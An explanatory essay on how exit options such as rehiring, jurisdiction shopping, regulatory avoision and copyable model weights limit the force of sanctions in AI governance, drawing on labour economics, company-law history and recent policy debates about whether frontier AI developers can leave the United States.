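# When exit options nullify sanctions in AI governance

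## What a sanction is, what an exit is, and when a penalty binds

AI governance is the rules and institutions through which companies, professions and governments try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on penalties. A board can dismiss an executive, an employer can fire an engineer, and a regulator can suspend a company's permission to sell a product. These penalties take away a position or limit what someone may do in it, so they are weaker when the person or company can carry on somewhere else. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in labour markets and in relations between citizens and states. AI companies add a complication because their most valuable product, a trained model, is a file that can be copied and moved.

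Suppose Ruth leads a team at an AI company and releases a model without the safety tests that company policy demands. The board finds out and fires her, but a rival hires her the following week to do the same work at nearly the same pay. The government then suspends the company's licence to operate the model, so the company moves the operation to a subsidiary in a country that requires no licence. Finally, the government orders the company to withdraw the model, but the company had published it months earlier, and thousands of people have copies on their own machines. The work has hardly slowed, even though the board and the government have done everything in their power.

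### Overseers, venues and three ways out

A sanction is a penalty that removes a party from a position or restricts what it may do. Measures that states take against other states are only one kind. An overseer is whoever can impose the sanction, such as an employer, a licensing body or a regulator. In Ruth's case, the overseers are the board and the government. A venue is where a party carries on its work, whether an employer, a jurisdiction, a market or a hosting service (a company that rents out computers on which others run their software). The exit option is the best alternative venue open to the sanctioned party, after accounting for the cost of moving there. Ruth may have ten offers, but only the best of them matters, and a better-paid offer on another continent may be worth less to her than a lower-paid one nearby.

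People exit by changing employers or founding their own company, and companies exit by changing jurisdiction. A company can move only the regulated activity and keep its head office where it is. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging or relocating an activity so that weaker rules apply to it.

Models themselves can also exit, because a trained model can be copied. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, these numbers start at more or less random values, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to improve the program's outputs as it processes huge quantities of text, images or other data. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the capacity of those chips to do arithmetic is called computing power, or compute.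 Only a small group of companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest current capability. Once training ends, anyone who holds the file of weights can copy it, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run, and such models are known as open weights. Copies of these models pass out of the overseer's reach even though the developer stays within it.

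### The cap on a penalty

How much does dismissal cost Ruth? Let V be what her present position is worth to her, and S the nominal sanction, meaning the loss she would suffer if she had nowhere to go. Let W be the worth of her best alternative and c the cost of moving to it. Once the sanction falls she can stay and bear S, or she can leave. Leaving swaps something worth V for something worth W and costs c on the way, so it makes her worse off by V − W + c. She takes whichever is cheaper:

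real loss = min(S, V − W + c)

The formula assumes that V is at least W − c. Otherwise, she would gain by leaving even without a sanction, and firing her would make her better off.

Deterrence also depends on the gain from the breach and the chance that the overseer catches it. If someone weighs only expected gains and losses, and keeps the gain even when caught, the threat deters them only if the chance of detection times the real loss exceeds the gain.

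Ruth's job is worth $1,000,000, the rival's offer is worth $950,000, and moving costs her $20,000. Dismissal is nominally a $1,000,000 sanction, but her real loss is $70,000 ($1,000,000 − $950,000 + $20,000). If the board catches half of all breaches, her expected loss is $35,000, so the sanction deters only breaches that bring in less than that. A $100,000 bonus for an early release is easily worth the risk.

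If the board adds a permanent bar on rehiring, or further penalties that hurt only those who stay, Ruth will not be affected because she will have left. Raising S makes a difference only up to the cap of 70. Accident law has a similar problem with defendants who cannot pay. A firm with assets of $1 million can lose no more from a $50 million judgment than from one for $1 million.

An overseer that cannot make the present position more attractive must therefore lower W or raise c. One way to lower W is a shared register of past sanctions that other employers or overseers can or must consult, like those for police officers, financial advisers and doctors. If a register cuts Ruth's best offer to 400, dismissal costs her 620 and deters gains up to 310, so the bonus is no longer worth the risk.

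| Case | S | W | c | Real loss | Deters gains below (50% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 50, job kept | 50 | 950 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Dismissal, rival hires freely | 1,000 | 950 | 20 | 70 | 35 |
| Nominal sanction five times as large | 5,000 | 950 | 20 | 70 | 35 |
| Moving made costly | 1,000 | 950 | 300 | 350 | 175 |
| Shared register | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 620 | 310 |

Better detection helps too, but with free hiring, even a board that caught every breach would deter only gains below 70. The cap also undermines a common enforcement strategy, in which an authority short of inspectors catches fewer offenders but punishes each one more harshly. To deter a gain of 50 with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the real loss must exceed 500. If exit limits the loss to 70, the overseer must catch about 72 of every 100 breaches to deter the same gain. With the register in place, catching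 one in twelve is enough.

A sanction binds if its target still loses a substantial amount after taking its best exit. How large that loss must be depends on the breach. A loss of 70 is plenty to stop someone from falsifying expenses but far too little to stop a company from releasing a product worth billions.

For companies, the counterpart of a register is extraterritorial reach, which means applying a jurisdiction's rules to conduct or companies outside its borders. If the old rules still apply after a company moves, the new location is worth less to it. A chokepoint is an input or service that every venue needs, few can supply and an overseer can reach. It can do more than extraterritorial reach because it lowers W at every venue at once. An employer can raise c by deferring part of someone's pay, which the person forfeits by leaving.

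Nobody observes V and W directly, and pay is only part of each. A researcher may care more about colleagues or access to computing power than about salary. Deterrence also depends on what the party believes about W before the breach. If Ruth has never heard of a register, it can't affect her decision about the tests, even though it will hurt her after she is dismissed.

### Hirschman on leaving, Shapiro and Stiglitz on firing

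The economist Albert Hirschman made exit a standard term of social science with his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can stay and complain, which he called voice, or they can leave. Hirschman thought economists had neglected voice and political scientists had neglected exit. The book has little on the state, a gap he partly filled in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), which collects cases where authority stays weak because leaving is easy. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described them in 1944, a chief who asked too much lost families to bands that seemed better run. Among the Kayapó, also of central Brazil, whoever lost a formal duel had to leave the village, and a breakaway group was apparently willing to fend for itself. So W can be a venue that the departing party sets up, as well as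 an offer from someone else.

Hirschman also described the rise of movable wealth in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe. Montesquieu noted at the time that money, bills of exchange, company shares and ships, unlike land and buildings, could pass from one country to another. Hirschman also observed that differences in income and wealth make the ability to leave very unequal. In the formula, W and c vary from person to person, so the same rule may bind a junior tester but barely constrain a famous researcher.

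Hirschman was mainly interested in members who leave an organisation that has let them down. With sanctions, the organisation is instead trying to discipline the member. His early treatment also left little room for c. In later reflections on the book, he acknowledged that he had generally treated exit as costless except where loyalty held people back, although it can be costly in other cases too.

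A closer ancestor of the formula is the economics of dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, started from a puzzle about full employment. If every worker can get another job at the going wage, the worst that can happen to someone who shirks is dismissal, and dismissal costs nothing. In their model employers cannot watch effort perfectly. A worker either puts in effort, at a personal cost e, or shirks and runs a risk q of discovery in each period. The worker will not shirk if

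q × (value of holding the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ e

with both values running over the worker's whole future. This has the same form as the deterrence condition above: the chance of detection times the loss, set against the gain. If a fired worker finds an equally good job at once, the bracket is zero and no amount of monitoring will satisfy the condition.

A single firm can open up a gap by paying more than its competitors, which amounts to raising V. The trouble is that its competitors have the same reason to do so, and once they all pay more the advantage is gone. But higher wages everywhere reduce hiring, unemployment appears, and the wait for the next job becomes the penalty. Shapiro and Stiglitz derived the lowest wage that prevents shirking:

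w = w̄ + e + (e/q)(b/u + r)

Here w̄ is the unemployment benefit, b the rate at which workers leave their jobs for unrelated reasons, u the unemployment rate and r the rate at which workers discount the future. The necessary wage rises sharply as unemployment falls. With made-up values of e = 1, q = 0.5, b = 0.1, r = 0.05 and no benefits, it is 3.1 at 10% unemployment, 5.1 at 5%, and 21.1 at 1%, and it grows without limit as unemployment approaches zero.

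This mechanism does not carry over directly to AI researchers. Shapiro and Stiglitz expected it to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled, blue-collar work. They also assumed that all workers are identical, so an employer learns nothing about a person from a past dismissal, and they called this the strongest assumption in the model. If employers look at a candidate's history, the stigma of dismissal can deter shirking even at full employment. A shared register is meant to have this effect. Moving expenses, search costs and the loss of skills useful only in the old job have a similar effect, and all of them belong in c.

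They also considered a performance bond, which the worker deposits and forfeits if caught. A bond avoids the cap because the worker cannot recover the money by leaving. But many workers could not afford the deposit, and the employer has a motive to accuse them falsely in order to keep it. Back-loaded pay similarly tempts employers to fire people just before the money falls due. Any overseer that raises c by holding something of value needs some check on its honesty.

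In the model, each firm that hires another worker makes unemployment slightly less unpleasant for everyone, which weakens the threat that all other firms rely on. The hiring firm does not consider this effect. Ruth's new employer is in the same position, because it gets her skills while the loss of discipline is spread across every company in the industry.

### Exit, the threat of exit, and leakage

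An exit is an event that can be counted, but a threat of exit can change what an overseer does without anyone leaving. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) makes this difference precise by turning Hirschman's scheme into a game. A government takes something of value from a citizen, who can leave, protest or submit. If she protests, the government either gives the thing back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The government gives way only when her threat to leave is credible, meaning that leaving would be better for her than submitting, and when it values her continued presence more than what it took.

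The same game fits a company that faces a new rule. Suppose the rule costs the company 100 and is worth 100 to the government, while the company's presence, with its jobs and taxes, is worth 150 to the government. Leaving would make the company 30 better off than complying. Lobbying costs 20, so a successful campaign would make it 80 better off, and it lobbies first. Keeping the rule and losing the company is worth 100 to the government, while dropping the rule and keeping the company is worth 150, so the government drops the rule and the company stays. If the company's presence were worth only 80, the government would keep the rule and the company would leave.

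A low number of departures is poor evidence that exit does not matter. Departures would be rare if moving were impossible, but also if the threat of moving always worked. Such a threat worked at OpenAI in 2023, when the board reinstated its dismissed chief executive after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A threat to leave is not strong evidence that exit matters either, because a company with nowhere better to go can still make one. Clark and colleagues stress how hard it is to infer power from observed behaviour, and here the inference can understate or overstate the power that exit gives.

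Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that reappears at another venue. Suppose companies in a country carry out 100 training runs of a certain kind each year. If the country bans these runs and 60 more a year take place abroad as a result, leakage is 60%. The ban still prevents 40 runs a year, which may or may not be enough to justify it.

Partial leakage also leaves some deterrence in place. Suppose a company's position is worth 1,000 and a breach would exclude it from its home market. With no alternative venue, it would lose the full 1,000, so a 50% chance of detection would deter breaches that gain it less than 500. If it can rebuild 60% of that value abroad, W is 600, the loss is 420 (including moving costs of 20), and the limit falls to 210, less than half its earlier level. The loss shrinks to little more than the cost of moving only as W approaches V.

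The target's loss and the rate of leakage can vary independently. If the register ruins Ruth's prospects but the rival hires someone else to do what she was doing, the sanction binds her and the activity leaks in full. If she goes to a bank instead, at the same salary, and nobody takes up her old work, there is no leakage, but she has lost almost nothing and her dismissal will not deter the next team leader. With published weights, the split can be extreme. A government may fine the publisher heavily enough to make every other developer hesitate, while each copy already downloaded still runs as before.

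## The view that exit defeats any overseer who acts alone

An overseer acting alone has little control over W, the worth of the best alternative, because W depends on other employers, governments and markets. People who hold this view expect that if one country tightens its AI rules alone, it will change where people do the work more than how carefully they do it. They also expect many governments to foresee this and leave their rules loose.

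### A regulator and a company, move by move

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two law professors and a computer scientist, describe AI regulation as a game in which each side responds to the other's last move. The government moves first and decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company either complies or evades. If the company evades, the government can tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company can still leave the market in response.

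A country can therefore end up with no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or the companies leaving. The mix is common where a government lacks the technical skill or political will to close loopholes, especially if enforcement needs help from other countries.

A company decides whether to comply with a rule by anticipating whether the government will enforce it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a market is worth 100 to a company, complying costs it 30 and evading costs it 10. The rule is worth 40 to the government, but enforcing it across borders would cost 60. The government will not spend 60 to gain 40, so the company evades and keeps 90 instead of the 70 it would keep by complying. If other governments helped and enforcement cost only 20, the government would enforce the rule. A company that evaded would then have to comply anyway and keep only 60, so it would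 do better to comply at once and keep 70. If complying cost 120, more than the market is worth, the company would leave.

Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe. The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi non-profit foundation, cites a survey in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported delayed launches and a third said they had removed features to comply. Companies have an interest in reporting such burdens, and the EU's AI Act may not cover many of the British developers surveyed.

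Lancieri and colleagues point out that a company's withdrawal from a country protects the country's citizens, though they lose access to the newest technology. This fits poorly with the view that exit defeats the overseer. The overseer's rule fails only if the danger can still come in from outside, for example when someone abroad uses a model to attack the country's computer networks.

### Arbitrage or fragmentation

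*AI regulation*, by Lancieri and the same co-authors (2025), describes a trade-off that governments and companies face together. If each government regulates only at home and accepts differences abroad, companies can choose the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. Governments can prevent this by applying their rules across borders or closing off their markets, but companies then have to build separate products for separate places and lose the savings from selling one model everywhere. The paper identifies four possible worldwide outcomes.

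| Outcome | What governments do | What a company looking for a way out finds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Regulate at home and accept some arbitrage | A choice of venues, with sales across borders still possible |
| International harmonisation | Agree treaties, mutual recognition or joint rules | Few weaker venues among the countries that agreed |
| Unilateral imposition | One large jurisdiction regulates early and strictly | Following the strictest rules everywhere may be cheaper than making several versions |
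| Global fragmentation | Insist on full control of AI at home | Separate products for each market, or no access |

Harmonisation would do most to help an overseer who is weak alone, and companies sometimes want it too. Merger rules moved closer together because a single authority can block an international merger, which gave everyone a reason to harmonise. For AI, the co-authors expect obstacles because countries have different interests, the stakes are high, and governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of security and industrial strategy. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that of the two largest powers, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home if it chooses, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

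Clubs of like-minded countries are easier to imagine, but a club lowers W only at its members' venues, so one capable outsider is enough to keep W high. Lancieri and colleagues predict what they call strategic fragmentation, in which governments guard their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate where it benefits them. They interpret the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety and transparency measures, as a push toward such fragmentation and a possible incentive to move operations to the United States.

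### Delaware and the race to the bottom

So far the government has set its rule first and the company has reacted. Governments also react to one another, as in the classic case of American company law. A business can incorporate in any US state, wherever it has its offices, and that state's law governs relations between its directors and shareholders. Changing states takes little more than paperwork and a vote, so c is close to zero. In the late nineteenth century New Jersey attracted corporations with permissive law and low fees, and Delaware copied it. When New Jersey, acting alone, tightened its law with seven statutes under Governor Woodrow Wilson, corporations turned to Delaware, which has kept the lead ever since.

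In a 1933 Supreme Court opinion, Justice Louis Brandeis described the states as competing in laxity. In 1974 the law professor William Cary made a similar charge against Delaware and called for national standards. When governments cut their standards one after another to attract or keep business, the process is called a race to the bottom.

For example, such a race starts when two countries each host AI investment worth 100, a safety rule would be worth 30 to either, and a country that regulates alone loses 50 of its investment to the other.

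- If both regulate, each has 130.
- If neither does, each has 100.
- If only one does, it has 80 and the other has 150.

Each country is better off without the rule whatever the other does, so both end up with 100 when they could have had 130. But if only 20 of the investment would move, a country that regulates alone has 110 instead of 100, and there is no race to drop the rule. The argument depends on whether the investment that would leave is worth more than the rule.

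The political scientist Daniel Drezner has called the race to the bottom a myth for related reasons. He argues that the theory wrongly assumes that governments listen only to capital, that rules cost enough to make companies relocate, and that no country's economy is large enough to give it a bargaining advantage. In labour law, though, the race may be hard to see in the laws themselves, because the economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that developing countries compete more over how strictly they enforce those laws than over what the laws say. These countries resemble the government in the game that keeps its rule but tolerates evasion.

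Company law is an imperfect guide to AI in other ways. Defenders of Delaware describe competition between states as a race to efficiency, since investors can pay less for shares in a company whose home state lets managers cheat them. Strangers harmed by an AI system can't put this pressure on its developer, so competition between governments over AI rules is more worrying. On the other hand, other states accept a Delaware charter as it stands, while a government can apply its AI rules to any product sold on its territory, wherever the seller is based.

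The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists regulatory arbitrage among the problems that are harder to handle without strong international coordination. It also warns that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others are not adopting comparable ones. But it lists costs of coordination too, including lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and long negotiations.

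Tshilidzi Marwala makes the warning more strongly in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026). He compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, and fears that escaping safety rules could become a competitive edge. He proposes that countries recognise one another's safety certificates and require auditable records of how a model was trained and tested as a condition of market access. Marwala names no developer that has moved. Economists have measured such shifts in banking and corporate tax, but the argument about AI still relies largely on analogy and on what companies say.

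The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun argues that the major AI companies experiment on vulnerable populations in countries with permissive rules while relying on global markets (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

### Exit without moving

A company can sometimes escape a rule without leaving the jurisdiction, by changing what it sells or what role it plays. Legal scholars call this avoision, conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) identified ways companies might do this under the EU's AI Act. They included only behaviour that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose and leaves the company better off than ordinary compliance would.

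They sorted a company's options by how much of the Act it would escape. The company can try to stay outside the law's scope by arranging its product so that it arguably does not count as an AI system or does not reach the EU market. It can seek an exemption, such as those for scientific research and open-source releases. Or it can accept that the Act applies and aim for a lighter category, since obligations depend on the type of AI, the level of risk and the company's role in supplying or using the system.

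Each approach has precedents elsewhere. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations that yielded similar plants the rules did not cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

Companies have an incentive to find a lawful way around the rules. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. Open defiance is dangerous because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. In the formula, the lawful alternative is a venue almost as good as the old one, because the company keeps its staff, offices and most of its customers. If a product is worth 100, a redesigned version is worth 98 and the redesign costs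 5, the company's real loss cannot exceed 7.

This kind of exit does not depend on a lax government abroad, so a worldwide treaty with the same gaps would allow it too. But an overseer acting alone can make it harder. Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, stricter criteria for the exemptions and independent risk assessments. Courts can also limit it. When Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover what happened on its remote servers, a federal court declined to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

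Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act itself, which was still new, and acknowledged that court rulings might make some of the strategies they described implausible. Their taxonomy can guide a search for avoision but doesn't measure how often companies engage in it. A later paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), argues that technologies that companies present as protective, from encryption to alignment techniques, can also be used to influence how the law applies to those companies.

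### How companies use the argument

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and asked for federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models, citing California's bill SB 1047 as an example. It argued that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

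In this account, Chinese competitors gain ground because the rule binds only American companies. This is leakage without exit, and it can hurt a government even if every company at home stays. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes the same complaint about rules in Europe, Brazil, India and elsewhere. The App Association, a trade group for app developers, predicts actual departures. It warns in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies European rules for digital markets.

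Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects more such statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri quotes Anthropic's warning that American developers might have to relocate overseas, though because of energy supply rather than safety law. OpenAI told the British government that companies decide where to train models partly on regulatory clarity, ease of compliance and the cost of infrastructure. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British group that supports start-ups, 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, though saying so did not commit them to moving.

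### Abiri's reply

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy that follows from these arguments, which is to give up safety oversight now to win the AI race and fix the resulting problems later. He argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions all hold.

The first assumption is that a short period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although private AI investment in the United States was more than ten times China's in 2024. The second assumption is that oversight slows developers enough to matter. He disputes this with two examples. Participants in a British testing scheme for new financial products raised 15% more funding, and median review times for American drug approval fell from 26.6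 months to about 9.9 after reforms that included fixed timetables. The third assumption is that getting there first makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, because its adversaries soon gain the same dangerous capabilities and the safeguards are gone.

Even if he is right on all three, a rule that is good for the country can still drive a company out. A company deciding whether to leave compares what it would keep by staying with what it would have elsewhere after paying to move. It has no reason to consider the effect on the public.

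Only the point about drag bears directly on that comparison, and the evidence for it is mixed. Companies chose to join the British scheme. Drug makers need American approval to sell in America wherever they are based, so they may be patient more because the market is valuable than because the rules are light. Abiri also notes that China delayed a chatbot made by the technology company Baidu for roughly six months during a mandatory security assessment. That makes China less attractive as a refuge, but it also shows that oversight can cause serious delay. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm.

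His answer on the flight of talent and capital is brief. He relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. This is a good reply to anyone who blames the gap on regulation. But for a European company thinking of leaving, those are also reasons why W is high in the United States, and if the company is already tempted to go, a modest new rule may be enough to make it leave.

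Evidence that leads are short-lived also supports this view. If researchers carry their knowledge from country to country and rivals catch up within months, more places can do the same work, and a rule in one country restrains a smaller share of it.

Abiri's argument is strongest on the government's side. In Clark and colleagues' game, a government gives way when it values the company's presence more than the rule, and Abiri offers reasons to value that presence less. Governments that took his advice might therefore keep more of their rules and see more companies leave, at least among those with a good place to relocate.

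## The view that the largest AI developers cannot leave

The largest American developers may have no good place to relocate to. Their home government can stop them from taking their chips and money abroad. Other governments can set conditions on access to customers the companies want to keep, no matter where a company has its head office.

### What a company would have to take with it

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the largest developers probably cannot escape their home government's leverage. Redwood considers a company that wants to escape American leverage entirely, perhaps because of restrictive federal rules or a quarrel like Anthropic's with the Department of War. Moving its head office to Toronto would not be enough, because the US government could still act through its suppliers if it rented computers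 from Amazon and kept its money in New York. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

Two sets of legal powers could stop this. One, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), controls which goods and technologies may leave the country. The EAR already cover AI chips, and according to Redwood Research, the president can change the list of controlled items at will. Taking a controlled item across the border counts as an export even if its owner stays the same, so the company would fall under the rules without selling anything. The government has already used the EAR to restrict exports to the Chinese technology company Huawei.

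The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects that condition to cover the loss of American control over frontier AI. A company that moved abroad without any of its chips would still need a foreign landlord, bank or supplier, and the president could block its dealings with them.

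Neither power requires a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison. A court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood Research thinks the ruling matters little here because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions.

| What must move | How the US government could block it | What happens if the company leaves it behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The EAR treat moving them abroad as an export | It must find new chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software |
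| Staff | Neither power is likely to stop individuals from emigrating | It loses whoever prefers to stay |
| Money | IEEPA allows the president to freeze funds and block transfers | It loses American investors and banks, and foreign banks that want to do business in the US |
| Intellectual property | IEEPA allows the president to block the transfer of weights | It must rebuild its models from what its staff remember |

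A secret departure is hard to imagine. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. Any shipping company or bank that helped would also be breaking the law.

Model weights are easier to hide because they are only files. Redwood Research replies that a highly capable model would look suspicious if it appeared abroad without a long training run. That suspicion may deter a company that plans to sell the model openly, but it is less of a deterrent to one that uses the model privately.

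*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The government can apparently use these controls against models as well as hardware, although one reader discussing *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the forum LessWrong doubted that export rules currently cover weights at all.

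### Leaving the assets behind

A company's leaders could still give up its American assets and fly out with their savings. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Frontier developers get most of their data centres from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have almost all of their AI data centres in the US. The size of the loss is uncertain because Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is. Raising money would also be a problem. Another LessWrong reader cited Crunchbase figures that put American venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion, about 60% of the world total, compared with $58 billion in Europe.

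In the formula, the barriers lower W. With Ruth's figures, a company that could take everything with it would lose only 70 by leaving. If it could take only its willing staff and what they know, W might fall from 950 to 150, and the loss would rise to 870. The company would then stay and accept almost any penalty.

In Clark and colleagues' terms, a developer that would lose most of its value by leaving has no credible threat to use in bargaining with the federal government, although it can still threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere.

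Redwood Research expects Washington to resist a move to an allied country too, since even a friendly government might use frontier AI against American interests. It notes that the US has pressured foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings and threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China. Some LessWrong readers doubted that any suitable refuge exists, because a country rich enough to host a frontier developer is usually either a great power or closely tied to one. Others suggested Canada or Saudi Arabia.

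### Slow departures and new companies

The argument is most convincing about a sudden, complete departure. A company might move gradually, opening an office abroad one year and a data centre the next, until little of it remained in the US. Redwood Research predicts a backlash against this as well, and points out that cutting ties with American banks and cloud providers would be difficult at any speed. The Biden administration had a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the US, but the government later rescinded it.

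The case that the largest developers cannot leave looks weakest if they move gradually. Chips age quickly, so after a few years the location of today's hardware matters less than where companies install its replacements. Companies are already building data centres in the Middle East, and each new one looks like ordinary business. A president would have to decide that a series of investments had become a departure, and by then much of the company might already be abroad.

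Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* suggests that companies will become more mobile as AI agents do a larger share of their work, because more of their labour can move between data centres and fewer decisions depend on where skilled people want to live. It accepts that head offices, shareholders and specialised equipment still tie companies to places. This mobility would help a frontier developer only if it could find enough computing power abroad, which depends on access to chips.

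Staff can also leave to found or join a company that was never American. The LessWrong readers' main example was the French developer Mistral, since many of its people came from Meta and Google DeepMind and the US government has not objected. Redwood Research agrees that staff can leave, but says they cannot take the old company's intellectual property, money or enough chips. It also expects a stronger political reaction if many people leave at once than if they leave gradually.

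So the barriers do more to preserve the American lead than to stop people from avoiding American rules, because a researcher who dislikes a rule can work elsewhere under a different one, even if the new employer is behind. How much that matters depends on how fast the new employer can catch up. One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader thought distillation made catching up fairly easy, while another replied that it could not put a company ahead of the frontier.

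Smaller developers can leave more easily. A few thousand smuggled chips would be almost useless to a frontier developer but might be enough for a company that trains modest models. Such a company also has less money for the government to freeze, and its departure would attract less attention. Redwood Research's case rests partly on the shock a frontier developer's exit would cause, which it compares to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

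### Who can hold a company

Both powers belong to the president and bind a company only if the president uses them. One LessWrong reader asked how this fits with the government's willingness to let the chip designer Nvidia sell to China. Redwood Research treats those sales as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than Redwood would otherwise expect, but sees important differences. When Nvidia exports chips, its profits, jobs and taxes remain in the US, and the government can stop later shipments. If a frontier developer leaves, some of its profits leave too, and bringing the company back would be hard.

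These are good reasons to expect that a president would generally block a departure, but they are weaker when the company is leaving to escape a rule the president also dislikes. If Congress passed a safety law over the president's objections, for instance, the agency trying to enforce it would need help from a president who had little wish to give it.

A state attorney general is in a weaker position, because neither the EAR nor IEEPA stops a company from moving within the US. Tesla and SpaceX, for example, moved their legal home from Delaware to Texas, and Delaware could not freeze their assets to prevent it. If California punished a developer for breaking a state safety law, the developer could likewise move its head office to another state without exporting any chips.

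The federal government's power to keep an AI company from moving abroad does not help the company's board keep its staff. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft. Both companies were American, so the move would not have involved taking anything abroad. A company can enforce its contracts and protect its trade secrets, but it cannot use export controls to stop a researcher from joining a domestic rival.

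### The pull of the market

A state that cannot keep a company within its borders can still set conditions for what the company sells there. Those conditions can spread to other states, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect, after California's strict environmental standards. A manufacturer that has to build a cleaner product for California may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to make two. Other states can then adopt the stricter standard at less cost to the manufacturer. Standards therefore rise instead of falling as they do in Delaware's case, though the evidence for this is limited to some sectors.

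Anu Bradford extended the idea to the world economy and called it the Brussels effect, meaning the EU's ability to set global standards through its market alone. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for it:

- The market is so large and wealthy that global companies can rarely afford to avoid it.
- The government has institutions capable of writing and enforcing detailed rules.
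- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers usually stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
- Companies have strong reasons to behave the same way in every market, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Whether the rule spreads depends on non-divisibility, meaning that a company cannot easily separate its markets. Non-divisibility is strongest for international mergers, which a single authority can block. In other cases, making separate versions of a product is technically awkward or too expensive. A company that can easily separate its markets can obey the EU in Europe and do as it likes elsewhere, so what Lancieri and colleagues call unilateral imposition does not happen.

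An AI company can easily switch off a feature for European users, but a training run produces one set of weights, and training a second set for Europe could be very expensive. Rules about training are therefore more likely than rules about features to change what a company does worldwide, provided it wants to sell the model in Europe.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on the EU's AI rules, notes that compliance may make products more expensive or less useful. If European customers then bought much less, the market would shrink and companies would have less reason to adapt. According to the research, demand for at least some of the affected products would probably hold up fairly well.

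### What the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and users outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it. If a recruitment company in New York runs an AI system to rank applicants for a client in Paris, the Act applies even if the company's computers are outside the EU.

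Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce the model's risks, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its first choice, with formal powers available when those fail.

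Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. He also warns that the office is understaffed, which makes it less likely to detect violations and so weakens the deterrent effect of even a very large fine.

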